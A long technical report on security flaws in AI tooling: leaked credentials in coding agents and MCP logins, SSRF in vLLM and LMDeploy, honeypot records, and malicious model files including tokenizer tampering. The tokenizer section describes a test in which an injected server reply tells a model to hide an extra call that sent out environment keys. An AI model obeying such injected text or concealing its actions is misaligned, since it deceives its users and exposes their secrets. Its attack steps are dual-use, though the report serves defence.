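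Checkmarx's *CVE-2026-21852* scores the flaw at 5.3 out of 10. That seems low for a leaked key that may give access to all of a team's files, although the exposure depends on what the team has stored. Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists versions before 2.0.65 as vulnerable. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) says users with automatic updates had already received the fix when the advisory came out in January 2026.

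Claude Code now makes no requests until the user has agreed to trust the folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu do not describe any new limit on the address that the settings file can specify, so a developer who agrees without reading the file could presumably still send the key to a stranger's server. Anthropic can't simply remove the setting, because it has legitimate uses, such as routing requests through a company's own proxy. It could instead accept the setting only from the user's own configuration, though this would be somewhat less convenient for teams.

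### A link that names the gateway

OpenClaw, the agent from the Telegram tests, had a similar flaw that an attacker could exploit with just a link. Its owner manages it through a web page called the Control UI. The page connects to a gateway, the program that controls the agent, and logs in with a token stored in the browser.

The Control UI took the gateway's address from the query string of its own URL. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that the page did not check this address, connected as soon as it loaded and sent the stored token in its first message. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that the page did not ask for confirmation. An attacker could put their server's address in a link to the victim's Control UI. If the victim clicked the link, or visited a malicious site that opened it, the page sent the token to the attacker.

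With the token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway, loosen the limits on the agent's tools and run commands on the victim's computer. Many owners set the gateway to accept connections only from the same machine, but this didn't prevent the attack because the victim's browser made the connection from that machine.

The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and a fix in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January 2026. The coding mistake resembles the one in Claude Code, but the score is higher because of what the stolen token can do.

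A second way to reach the same setting turned up within weeks. OpenClaw's agent has a tool for managing the gateway, and the tool also accepted an address as an input. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) reports that this could make OpenClaw's machine try to connect to addresses someone else chose. Since a model fills in the inputs of a tool call, a prompt injection might supply the address. The advisory mentions only the connections, not a stolen token.

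### Logging in to an agent's tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Each tool sits behind an MCP server, which may belong to a company the user knows little about. If the server requires a login, the agent's software has to find out where to log in. As with a registry, this search can start with a 401 reply. Speakeasy's *v0.23.3* release notes describe a platform that looks for a login service after a 401 even if the reply doesn't name one.

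The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. MCP documentation describes how this works in the Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers. The Inspector opens the login service in a browser, where the user signs in and consents. The service then sends the browser back to the Inspector with a short code, which the Inspector exchanges for tokens before retrying its request.

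At this stage the software has no stored secret to send to the wrong host, so the exchange is safer than Ollama's. But suppose a hostile MCP server directs the user to the genuine login service for their work account. The user recognises the page and signs in. The agent's software then passes the resulting token to the hostile server, which tries it on the user's email.

To prevent this, the software can specify which server the token is for. According to the software company Zuplo, Claude does this in both the login request and the token request, using the `resource` parameter from the internet standard RFC 8707. The login service records that server in the token as the "audience". The email service should then reject the token because its audience is a different server. The June 2025 version of the MCP specification requires clients to send this parameter and servers to reject tokens meant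 for a different audience. It also forbids MCP servers from passing a client's token on to another service.

The protection requires every party to follow the rules, so a stolen token still works if the login service ignores the parameter or the email service never checks the audience. The parties also have to write the server's address the same way. Claude uses lower case for the scheme and host, keeps the path, and leaves out any final slash or default port. Zuplo advises operators to compare against that form instead of what the user typed. An overly strict comparison locks out honest users, which gives operators a reason to turn the check off.

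The code that the browser brings back also needs protection, because the Inspector receives it over an unencrypted connection. The Inspector's command-line version therefore accepts the code only at an address on the user's own machine, and no option can override this, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The return address must also match the registered one exactly, so `localhost` and `127.0.0.1` count as different addresses even though both lead to the same program.

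### Binding a secret to its host

In all these cases, a client should store each secret with the host it belongs to and check that host before every request that would include the secret. Soph's repair to git-sync follows this rule. The check should include the scheme and port, as it does in uv. If a service has a separate login host, the user or operator can add it to the record, in a place where strangers can't write. A credential broker, a separate program that holds secrets for an agent, can make the same check.

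| Case | What supplied the new address | Would binding have protected the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | The registry's realm value | Yes, if the record names the registry that issued the credential; matching the realm to the current registry is not enough |
| Distribution | The other registry's realm value | Yes, with that registry's real token server on the record |
| git-sync | A redirect | Yes; this is the actual repair |
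| Claude Code | A settings file in the project | Yes, if a project file cannot change the record |
| OpenClaw's Control UI | The query string of a link | Yes; the token belonged to the owner's gateway |
| A hostile MCP server | The server's choice of login service | Yes, through the token's audience, if other services check it |
| oras-go | The registry's realm value | Yes for credentials, but the client could still connect to an internal address |
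| OpenClaw's gateway tool | An input to a tool call | No secret is known to have leaked; the connection would still go ahead |

For Nvidia's registry, an operator would have to approve `authn.nvidia.com` once, after confirming that it belongs to Nvidia. That is little work for a host that rarely changes. The cases in the last two rows of the table need a different defence, because a request without any credential can still do damage if it reaches a machine that accepts requests from inside the network without authentication.

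## How can a server be made to fetch from its own internal network?

An inference server that downloads pictures from addresses in its users' requests may sit on the same network as internal services that ask for no password. A stranger can then use it to reach them. This form of server-side request forgery (SSRF) takes four steps:

1. The attacker asks the model to describe a picture and gives an internal address, such as a page on a machine at 10.0.0.5, as the picture's location.
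2. The server connects to that address from inside the network.
3. The internal service answers, as it would answer any other machine on the network.
4. The server tries to decode the answer as a picture, then sends the attacker either the model's reply or an error.

The attacker only needs to be able to ask the model a question. Operators of vLLM can require an API key for this, but vLLM's *Security* guide warns that the key protects only some of the server's paths. One unprotected path, `/invocations`, gives access to the same inference functions as the protected paths, so it presumably accepts image URLs too.

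*CVE-2026-33626* (2026), a report by the cloud security company Sysdig, lists what an attacker can expect to find near an inference server. This often includes a Redis database for caching prompts, a MySQL or Postgres database for recording usage, and an internal control page. The server itself typically has broad access to its operator's cloud storage, including models and training data.

### What the attacker gets back

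In the most damaging kind of SSRF, the server returns whatever it fetched to the attacker. In blind SSRF, it makes the request but doesn't return the response. An inference server falls between the two because it tries to decode the response as an image. If the internal address serves an image, such as a chart on a monitoring page, the attacker can ask the model to describe it. If the address serves text, the decoding should fail, and the attacker may see only an error.

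Advisories can blur this distinction. Before version 0.12.3, LMDeploy, an inference toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, fetched any image URL beginning with `http` (CVE-2026-33626). According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026), an attacker could point it at cloud credentials and receive them.

The test in the same advisory shows only that LMDeploy's image loader requests an address supplied to it, which is enough for blind SSRF. It doesn't show an attacker reading the reply. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, who discovered the flaw, started a small server on his own machine, gave the loader an address on it and recorded the request that arrived. The supposed stolen key in that address was a placeholder he had supplied.

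Blind requests can still reveal what is on an internal network. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an advisory about vLLM, explains that an attacker can find open ports from the server's response times and error messages. A closed port usually refuses a connection at once, whereas a missing machine may leave the server waiting until it times out. A working web page produces a different error because the server can't decode the reply. The attacker can map a network they can't connect to by trying one address after another.

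A blind request might also change the state of an internal service. In OSV's example, an attacker could make a vLLM server call an internal service and report false figures for its cache memory. llm-d, which coordinates vLLM servers across a cluster, might then add or remove servers wrongly, or even shut the system down. But vLLM fetches media with GET, which should not change anything under the web standard, so the example depends on an internal service that breaks this rule.

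### Keys from the metadata service

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), cloud machines get temporary keys from a metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254. Any process on the machine can normally request these keys, which carry whatever permissions the company has given that machine.

Tenable explains that in the original version of the AWS service, a single GET request returns the keys. Downloading a picture takes the same kind of request. If a server with an SSRF flaw returns the text it fetches, the attacker gets the keys and can generally use them from another computer.

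AWS introduced a second version, IMDSv2, in 2019. It requires two requests:

1. The program sends a PUT request for a session token, with a header that says how long the token should last.
2. The program sends a GET request for the keys, with the token in another header.

An attacker who controls only an image's URL can't complete either step of an IMDSv2 request, because the image loader always sends GET and the attacker can't add headers. Sysdig considers requiring IMDSv2 the most cost-effective defence against this kind of flaw.

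A session can last up to six hours, but AWS accepts its token only from the machine where the session began. AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* adds that the service rejects PUT requests with an `X-Forwarded-For` header. Proxies commonly add this header when they forward a request, so the rule helps stop an outsider from getting a token through a badly configured proxy.

AWS also limits how many network hops the reply to the PUT request can make. Sysdig recommends a limit of one. Software in a container usually connects through a virtual bridge, which counts as an extra hop, so with that limit the token never reaches the software.

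These protections help only if the operator turns off the original version, because otherwise an attacker can keep using it. They also don't protect the databases and control pages elsewhere on the network.

IMDSv2 is weaker against an attacker who can run code. vLLM has an optional tool that runs Python written by the model in a container that is not isolated from the network by default. vLLM warns that this code may be able to reach the metadata service and that prompt injection may influence what the model writes. The code can send a PUT request as easily as a GET, so the operator would have to rely on the hop limit or cut the container off from the network.

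### Four flaws in vLLM's downloads

vLLM downloads pictures, audio and video with a component called MediaConnector. It accepted addresses on the web and on the server's own disk. For the disk, it tried to restrict reading to a folder chosen by the operator. For the web, it had no adequate restriction on hosts, so it would connect to internal ones (CVE-2025-6242).

GitLab's *CVE-2025-6242* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10 and lists vLLM versions from 0.5.0 up to, but not including, 0.11.0 as vulnerable. Red Hat logged the flaw on 18 June 2025, with a disclosure deadline of 7 October, according to its *CVE-2025-6242 vllm* (2025).

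The fix was an allowlist, a list of the only hosts from which vLLM may download media, but the operator has to set it. vLLM's current guide warns that without one, a user can direct the server to internal services and the metadata address. An operator who upgraded to 0.11.0 and changed nothing else would therefore have remained exposed, even though a scanner that checks version numbers would have reported the flaw as fixed.

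Operators who did set the list could still be attacked, because vLLM used one library to read the host name for the check and another to make the request. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) explains that the two followed different URL parsing standards and handled backslashes differently. An attacker could write an address with two host names, so that vLLM checked the permitted one and connected to the other (CVE-2026-24779).

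GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) dates this flaw to January 2026 and lists 0.14.1 as the first fixed version. After the fix, vLLM checked addresses with urllib3, the parser behind the Requests library, which handled some of vLLM's downloads. Other downloads ran in the background through the aiohttp library, which had its own parser.

The same trick therefore worked again on the background downloads (CVE-2026-25960). According to Corgea's *vLLM has SSRF Protection Bypass*, urllib3 took the first name as the host and treated the backslash and everything after it as part of the path. aiohttp treated everything before the @ sign as a user name and connected to the second host. OSV's *CVE-2026-25960* (March 2026) lists 0.17.0 as the fixed version. It lists 0.15.1 for the earlier fix, whereas GitLab lists 0.14.1, but both versions are now out of date.

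The fourth flaw required no trick, because the function that downloaded media for vLLM's batch jobs, which process a file of requests together, didn't check URLs. NVD's *CVE-2026-34753 Detail* lists versions from 0.16.0 up to, but not including, 0.19.0 as vulnerable. vLLM had introduced its allowlist several versions earlier, but the batch function didn't use it.

The allowlist now covers both kinds of request. vLLM can still follow a redirect to a host outside the list, so the guide suggests that operators turn redirects off with a separate setting.

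### What a sound filter does

LMDeploy's fix blocked internal addresses rather than allowing only listed hosts, so users could still send images from anywhere on the public web. But the filter checked only the address in the request. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026), an attacker could submit the address of their own public server, which passed the check, and have that server redirect LMDeploy to an internal address.

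Versions up to 0.14.0 had this flaw, which George Chen discovered. In *CVE-2026-63764*, OX Security criticises the project's maintainers for 36 days of silence. The published records identify the fix by its code change rather than a release number, so operators have to check whether their copy includes it.

Stepansky's original advisory had suggested a short filter of its own. It looked up the host name and rejected the result if it fell into one of five ranges of internal addresses. The redirect problem applies to this filter too, and there are three other gaps:

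- It reads the host name with Python's `urlparse`, while LMDeploy downloaded pictures with Requests. Those are the tools that disagreed about backslashes in vLLM.
- It checks one address in the older IPv4 format. A host can have several addresses, including some in the newer IPv6 format, and the download might use one that the filter never checked.
- It returns only yes or no, so Requests has to look up the name again. An attacker who controls the domain can supply a public address for the check and an internal one for the download. This is called DNS rebinding.

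A sound filter has to make sure that the program connects to the same place it checked. It can do this in five steps:

1. Parse the address once. Reject it if it uses a scheme other than `http` or `https`, or contains a backslash or a user name. Build the request from the parsed parts, so that no other parser has to interpret the original text.
2. Look up the host name and collect all its IP addresses, in both formats.
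3. Reject the request if any of them is not an ordinary public address. This rules out the machine itself, private networks and the metadata service, as well as IPv6 addresses that have an internal IPv4 address inside them.
4. Connect to one of the checked IP addresses without looking up the name again. Keep the original host name for the Host header and the certificate check.
5. If the server replies with a redirect, return to step 1 with the new address.

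Step 4 takes the most work because HTTP libraries usually accept a host name and look up the address themselves. The developer has to replace that part of the library or use a library that allows this. If the program sends its traffic through a proxy, the proxy may do the lookup, in which case steps 2 to 4 have to happen there.

Encryption gives some protection against rebinding, because an internal server can't normally present a valid certificate for the attacker's domain. The attacker can avoid this check by using an unencrypted `http` address, so a filter that accepts only `https` would be safer, though it would block some older sites.

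Some companies keep pictures on an internal server that the inference server needs to reach. The operator can make an exception for that host and port without opening the rest of the network. An allowlist can also be added to the five steps, as a check on the host name after step 1. Every download should go through the same function, or a new feature may skip the filter, as vLLM's batch runner did.

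Sysdig also recommends blocking outbound traffic from inference servers, except to model storage and logging services. A firewall acts on the actual connection, regardless of how a parser read the address. If applied strictly, though, this rule would stop the server from downloading pictures from the public web, so users would have to send them directly.

Network controls also miss some internal requests. A request to 127.0.0.1 never leaves the machine, so a firewall elsewhere on the network can't block it. In a cluster, the inference server contacts other internal machines as part of its normal operation, and according to OSV, software such as llm-d can't easily distinguish those requests from ones that a user caused.

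### Attacks on decoy servers

The clearest evidence that attackers use these flaws comes from honeypots, decoy servers that security companies put online to record attacks. Sysdig set up a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy soon after GitHub listed the flaw in its main database on 21 April 2026. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the listing.

One IP address in Hong Kong sent ten requests in about eight minutes. Six of them used the image loader:

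| Time (UTC) | Where the attacker pointed the image loader | What the attacker could learn or gain |
|---|---|---|
| 03:35 | The AWS metadata service | Cloud keys, if the server returned the reply |
| 03:37 | The usual Redis port on the same machine | Whether Redis was running |
| 03:41 | A public service that records incoming requests | Whether the flaw worked and the server could reach the internet |
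| 03:43 | Port 8080 on the same machine | Whether it had a second web service, perhaps a control page |
| 03:43 | The usual MySQL port on the same machine | Whether MySQL was running |
| 03:43 | Port 80 on the same machine | Whether it had an ordinary web server |

The other four requests went directly to LMDeploy. The attacker loaded its front page, read its list of functions, tried a second model and called a function that disconnects servers in a cluster. That function required no authentication by default in the vulnerable versions.

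Sysdig found no public attack code at the time and concludes that the advisory contained enough detail to build the attack. The 12-hour figure understates how long the attacker had, because LMDeploy's own project page had carried the advisory since 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig counts from a later point because advisories on individual project pages are hard to search for. An operator who waits for a monthly update would have been too late in either case.

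Attackers have also tested Ollama, whose download function accepts a web address in place of a model's name. GreyNoise, which tracks attacks across the internet, reports a campaign against its Ollama honeypots (decoy servers) from October 2025 to January 2026. The attackers gave the honeypots addresses that would record a visit, a standard test for blind SSRF. They used 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, and activity peaked over Christmas with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. The campaign also targeted connections to Twilio, a text-messaging service.

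GreyNoise reported 91,403 attack sessions over the whole period, but at most 10,934 of them belonged to the SSRF campaign. The other 80,469 came from a separate operation that looked for ways to use commercial models through misconfigured proxies.

GreyNoise thinks the people behind the SSRF campaign were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters", but suggests that some may have gone further than researchers should. Almost all the attacks had the same technical fingerprint, which points to a common automated tool.

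Zenity Labs recorded a few dozen similar requests from three IP addresses between 24 March and 11 April 2026. Several security services had already flagged the addresses as malicious, which makes Zenity more suspicious of the senders. However, one address was an exit point for Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Its bad reputation is weak evidence because many unrelated people share the address.

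Ollama's error messages distinguish a refused connection from a timeout or a failed attempt at encryption, so an attacker could use them for more than testing for the flaw. Zenity Labs lists the flaw as CVE-2026-5530, affecting versions up to 0.18.1, and reported no patch from Ollama.

An exposed Ollama server may also be able to reach a cloud metadata service. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* found that the largest cloud companies hosted 32% of the publicly exposed Ollama servers it studied. Another 32% were on telecom and home networks, where an attacker is more likely to find office equipment or a home router.

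There is less evidence of attacks on vLLM. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" for the second parser flaw, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-25960 (GCVE-0-2026-25960)* (2026), and for the batch flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-34753*. For LMDeploy's redirect flaw, CISA knew of a working demonstration and judged that the attack could be automated, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-63764*. These entries record what CISA knew when it made each assessment, and it might never learn of a quiet attack on a private server.

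Honeypots show that people are looking for these flaws, but not how many real servers have lost data. The companies that run them often sell protection against the same attacks, and one person with an automated tool can produce thousands of sessions. Because a honeypot on the open internet has no customers, it also misses attacks in which a customer of a real AI service uses an ordinary account to send that service an internal address.

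## What can a downloaded model make its loader fetch or run?

Ollama's token flaw arose while the program was logging in to download a model, but the downloaded files can cause problems too. A user requests a model by name, but the repository's owner decides which files that name refers to. Several of those files can specify other files, repositories or Python functions for the loader to use.

| File | What it normally holds | What a malicious version can do |
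|---|---|---|
| Weights in pickle format | The numbers produced by training | Call a Python function while the loader reads the file |
| Weights in safetensors format | The same numbers | Run no code, by design |
| `config.json` | The architecture and other settings | Name Python code for the loader to fetch and import |
| `tokenizer.json` | The vocabulary that converts text to numbers and back | Change addresses and commands in the model's output |
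| Python files | Code for an architecture that the library lacks | Do anything the user's account can do |
| A `.keras` archive | Settings and weights together | Name Python functions for the loader to call |

### Weights that contain instructions

A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding Python objects. These can include the name of a function for the loader to call, which is useful for objects that don't reduce to plain data. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands, and the loader will call it during loading, before the user has asked the model anything.

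PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a setting called `weights_only` that restricts its pickle reader. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that the reader then accepts only arrays of numbers and simple values, and doesn't import other code. The file is still a pickle, so the protection depends on the restricted reader having no flaws. In April 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-32434, that let a crafted file run code even with the setting on. NVD rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*.

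Safetensors has no instruction for calling a function. ONNX describes a model as a graph of operations from a limited list, which makes code execution unlikely but rules out some models. TensorFlow's SavedModel format also stores a graph, but TensorFlow's developers describe it as insecure when the model comes from an untrusted source.

Digregorio and colleagues argue that weights-only formats move the problem of trust from the weights to the architecture code, which may still come from a stranger.

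Malicious weight files exist. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months of monitoring. They also report that the security company Protect AI had flagged 51,700 models by April 2025. Protect AI counted anything "unsafe or suspicious", so most of those models may be harmless files in a risky format.

### "Safe" formats for complete models

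Some formats try to store a model's architecture and weights together without using pickle. Digregorio and colleagues compared the documentation of five machine-learning frameworks and five model hubs, then studied the source code of two formats that store complete models and offer safer loading. These were the format used by Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and Skops, which stores scikit-learn models. The researchers found six new flaws, each of which let a model file run code as it loaded.

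A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive with a `config.json` that lists the model's layers. Keras's safe mode, on by default, refuses layers that contain stored Python code. However, the configuration could also name an existing Python function as a layer, and Keras barely checked which one. Researchers named a function that runs system commands (CVE-2025-1550). Keras 3.9 restricted the names to trusted modules, mostly its own.

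The researchers got around this by using functions inside Keras itself. One function could download a file of the attacker's choosing (CVE-2025-8747), a flaw that a researcher at the software company JFrog found independently. Another turned off safe mode, which let the model run any code (CVE-2025-9906).

Keras also still accepted an older format, HDF5. If a user loaded an HDF5 file with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting without a warning (CVE-2025-9905). Google's security team declined to fix this and told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", but the Keras developers fixed it in version 3.11.3.

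Skops lists any unfamiliar types in a file and refuses to load it until the user approves them. In two of its three flaws, Skops checked one name and used another, much as vLLM checked one host and connected to a different one. A user could approve what looked like an ordinary integer, and the file would then run code. Version 0.12.0 fixed both flaws. In the third, the feature that writes a model's documentation page silently fell back to a pickle-based format.

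Keras and Skops both store model descriptions in JSON, a data format that can't run code on its own. Their loaders were dangerous because they looked up names in the JSON and called the functions they found.

### What the remote code setting promises

The `trust_remote_code` setting is off by default. When it is off, Transformers is supposed to load a model using only the code already installed on the machine. Users have good reason to turn it on for a new architecture, because without the repository's Python files they would each have to write the missing code.

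Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, measured how common such code is on five model hubs. They counted repositories with a custom-code tag or with Python files whose names loaders look for:

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | All repositories | Share with custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | about 2.1 million | 1.7% |
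| OpenCSG | 6,165 | about 193,000 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | about 69,000 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | all |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | all |

Most people can therefore leave the setting off most of the time. Some well-known models are exceptions, such as DeepSeek-R1, whose repository has its own configuration code.

The researchers also looked for dangerous code in these repositories. They identified 67,009 of 128,487 Python files that could run during loading and checked them with four scanning tools. One, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but about 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which programmers use to catch mistakes and which rarely matter for security. Another, YARA, compared files with 7,657 rules, many of them malware signatures. On Hugging Face, 83% of its matches were for a 3D drawing format.

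These results show how many models need permission to run code, but not how many of them contain malicious code. The scanners mostly found careless programming, and the researchers don't treat the YARA matches as confirmed malware.

They also read more than 600 online discussions about the setting. Many developers thought turning it on only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model. None of the five hubs offered a full sandbox (a restricted environment) for custom code during loading, so a developer who misunderstood the setting could give a stranger access to their whole account.

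### A configuration field that fetched code

In 2026, Pluto Security, an AI security company, disclosed a way to run code from a repository with the setting off (CVE-2026-4372). The attack used kernels, which are pieces of optimised code for demanding calculations. Transformers can download kernels for attention, the calculation that lets a language model relate the words in a text to one another. The attack worked like this:

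1. Transformers read the model's `config.json` and copied every field into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use.
2. One internal field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selected the code for attention.
3. If the field's value looked like `owner/name`, Transformers treated it as a kernel repository on Hugging Face and downloaded the kernel.
4. Python imported the kernel, which ran whatever code its owner had put there.

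None of these steps checked `trust_remote_code`. The user ran the normal loading command, saw no warning and could still get a working model. Meanwhile, the attacker's code could read cloud keys, passwords and source code, and send them to another server.

The Transformers developers had anticipated part of the problem. The library removed the internal field when saving a configuration, and it replaced the public version of the field with the user's choice when reading one. But it didn't remove the internal field when reading, so the attacker could put a value there.

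GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security says the flaw affects only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had installed the optional `kernels` package. This narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security traces the flaw to a specific change released on 29 August 2025. Version 5.3.0 fixes the flaw.

Pluto Security counted 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions before the fix, a figure repeated in SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). This greatly overstates the number of exposed machines, because the `kernels` package was downloaded only about 1.7 million times in the same period, and that probably includes repeated installations by automated systems. Pluto Security replies that the package is common on machines with graphics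 processors, which often hold valuable credentials. That makes each exposed machine more attractive to an attacker, but there were still far fewer of them than 232 million.

A CISA assessment from 26 May 2026, included in GCVE's record, lists no exploitation. But such an attack leaves few traces, so a victim might not have known to report it.

Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto Security's first report. Transformers now ignores the internal field and a similar one. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. That requirement should protect users even if an attacker finds another way to supply a kernel's name. Pluto Security would prefer Transformers to accept only approved fields, because a list of banned fields can miss the next dangerous one.

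Many users had no obvious reason to upgrade quickly. The release notes mentioned a security fix in a single item about kernels, without describing the danger, and the public CVE record appeared 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

### Consent from the wrong place, or too late

The setting protects a user only if every part of the loader checks it before fetching or running code and uses the value the user chose. Two other flaws in Transformers broke this rule in different ways.

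The first flaw, CVE-2026-5241, affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026) reports that in Transformers 5.2.0, the model's configuration file could contain its own value for `trust_remote_code`. Transformers used that value when it loaded a nested part of the model, so an attacker's file could turn the setting back on after a user had turned it off. The flaw's severity score is 8.0 out of 10.

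Some repositories contain a Python file that changes how the model generates text. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent*, a note from Carnegie Mellon University's vulnerability coordination centre (CERT/CC), describes how Transformers fetched this file and copied it into a local cache before asking whether the user trusted it (CVE-2026-80047). If the user said no, the code didn't run, but the file stayed on the disk. The library's other main loading functions ask before they fetch any code.

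The attacker's leftover file does no harm by itself, but CERT/CC warns that if the loader reuses the same cache location, it may later run that file while loading a model the user trusts. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) describes the same risk and scores the flaw at 7.8, the same as CVE-2026-4372. That seems high, because the attack also depends on the user later loading a trusted model, and neither record describes a demonstration.

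The latest revision of CERT/CC's note, from 24 September 2026, lists versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 as vulnerable and 5.17.0 as fixed. On 1 September, CERT/CC had listed 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 and no fix, so someone who relied on that range and moved to version 5.9 would still have the flaw. CERT/CC also advised users in the earlier revision to inspect or clear the cache, which is still worth doing after an upgrade because upgrading presumably leaves old files in place.

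Transformers also has tools that convert models from one format to another. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes one that built Python code from text in a model file and ran it. The attack worked only if the user converted a malicious file, but a cautious user might do so because conversion is a common way to get rid of pickle weights.

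### One edited entry in the vocabulary

A language model outputs a series of numbers, and the tokenizer looks up each one in its vocabulary to find the matching piece of text. If someone edits a vocabulary entry, the same number turns into different text, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) shows that editing a model's vocabulary can redirect an agent's web requests. Divyanshu, working for the AI security company HiddenLayer, edited the vocabulary entry in Microsoft's Phi-4 for `://`, which appears in every web address. When the model wrote an address in a tool call, the edited entry turned it into a request to a proxy, with the original address in the query string. The proxy logged the request and passed it on, so the agent still got the right page.

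The proxy's owner would see everything in the original address, including any key or private link. If the agent's tool also attached a token to every request without checking the host, the proxy would receive the token too. Sending the token only to its proper host would prevent that leak, but the proxy's owner would still see the address.

Divyanshu also edited the entry for a common file-listing command so that the model's command deleted a file of secrets instead. In a third test, he changed a punctuation mark so that every tool call the model made was accompanied by an extra one. The extra call sent the machine's environment variables, which often contain keys, to a server he controlled. The server's reply contained a prompt injection instructing the model not to mention the extra call. The test machine held realistic keys for several services, and Divyanshu reports no real thefts.

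The attack works on models in safetensors, ONNX and GGUF (a format that packs a whole model into one file). Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so models fine-tuned from the tampered one can inherit the edit.

NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* also warns that an attacker can edit the tokenizer's vocabulary so that the model reads "deny" as "allow". NVIDIA considers an attacker who can write to the tokenizer file or its cache on the victim's system. An attacker who publishes a model doesn't need that access, because the victim downloads the edited file, but does have to persuade people to use a copy instead of the original publisher's version.

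### Flagged models in other people's software

A malicious or vulnerable model can do harm only if someone loads it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scanners had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories.

The most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face publishes for software tests. The second was a popular model that classifies the sentiment of text, which appeared in 449 repositories. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those had moved to safetensors.

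Because a repository can name a model without anyone running it, Nguyen and colleagues traced what the code did with the model's name in 1,156 Python files, excluding tests. They found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its reported weakness. In 48 places, the developer had explicitly turned on `trust_remote_code`. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included a check of the file's hash (a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file) or of where the model came from.

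The figure of 553 is probably too high. It includes 16 places where developers loaded a Keras model without specifying safe mode, but Digregorio and colleagues report that safe mode is on by default. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the original flags came from automated scanners, which make mistakes. The more reliable finding is that developers rarely add their own checks, so the safety of most programs depends on the loader's default settings.

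### Which defences would have worked?

The usual advice is to choose safe weight formats, fix the model's version, scan the files, load them offline and isolate the loader. Each of these defences helps with some of the cases above:

| Case | Safetensors weights | Pinned revision | Scanning | Offline loading | Isolated loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights that run code | Prevents it | Blocks later changes only | Catches some files | No help | Limits the damage |
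| Malicious Python with the setting on | No help | Blocks later changes only | Little help | No help once the code is on disk | Limits the damage |
| CVE-2026-4372 | No help | Doesn't cover the kernel's repository | Can search for the field | Blocks a new download | Limits the damage |
| CVE-2026-80047 | No help | Blocks later changes only | Little help | May not stop a local copy | Works if the operator deletes the cache |
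| Edited tokenizer | No help | Blocks later changes only | Needs a comparison with the original | No help | Little help |

A repository may contain pickle weights as well as safetensors, so it is worth requiring safetensors. Setting `use_safetensors=True` stops Transformers from loading pickle weights, but the configuration, tokenizer and Python files can still be malicious.

**Pinning** means asking for one exact version of a repository, identified by its commit hash. If an attacker later takes over the owner's account and changes the files, the user still gets the old ones. Pinning doesn't help if the files were malicious from the start. It also doesn't cover other repositories that the model's configuration points to, as it did in CVE-2026-4372. An attacker could have kept the kernel in that second repository harmless during review and changed it afterwards.

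**Scanning** works best on known attacks. Of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied, only Hugging Face documented automatic security scans of uploads. The researchers ran several scanners of the kind it uses on their own collection. These scanners, which mainly inspect saved model files such as pickles, flagged nothing in the Python code that could run during loading. Hugging Face's scanners also failed to detect files exploiting the flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found in Keras and Skops, so attackers could distribute such files undetected.

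Scans can also come too late. Pluto Security describes a malicious repository, discovered by HiddenLayer in 2026, that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours before its removal. Victims had to run a script from the repository themselves, so the number of infected computers may have been much lower than the download count.

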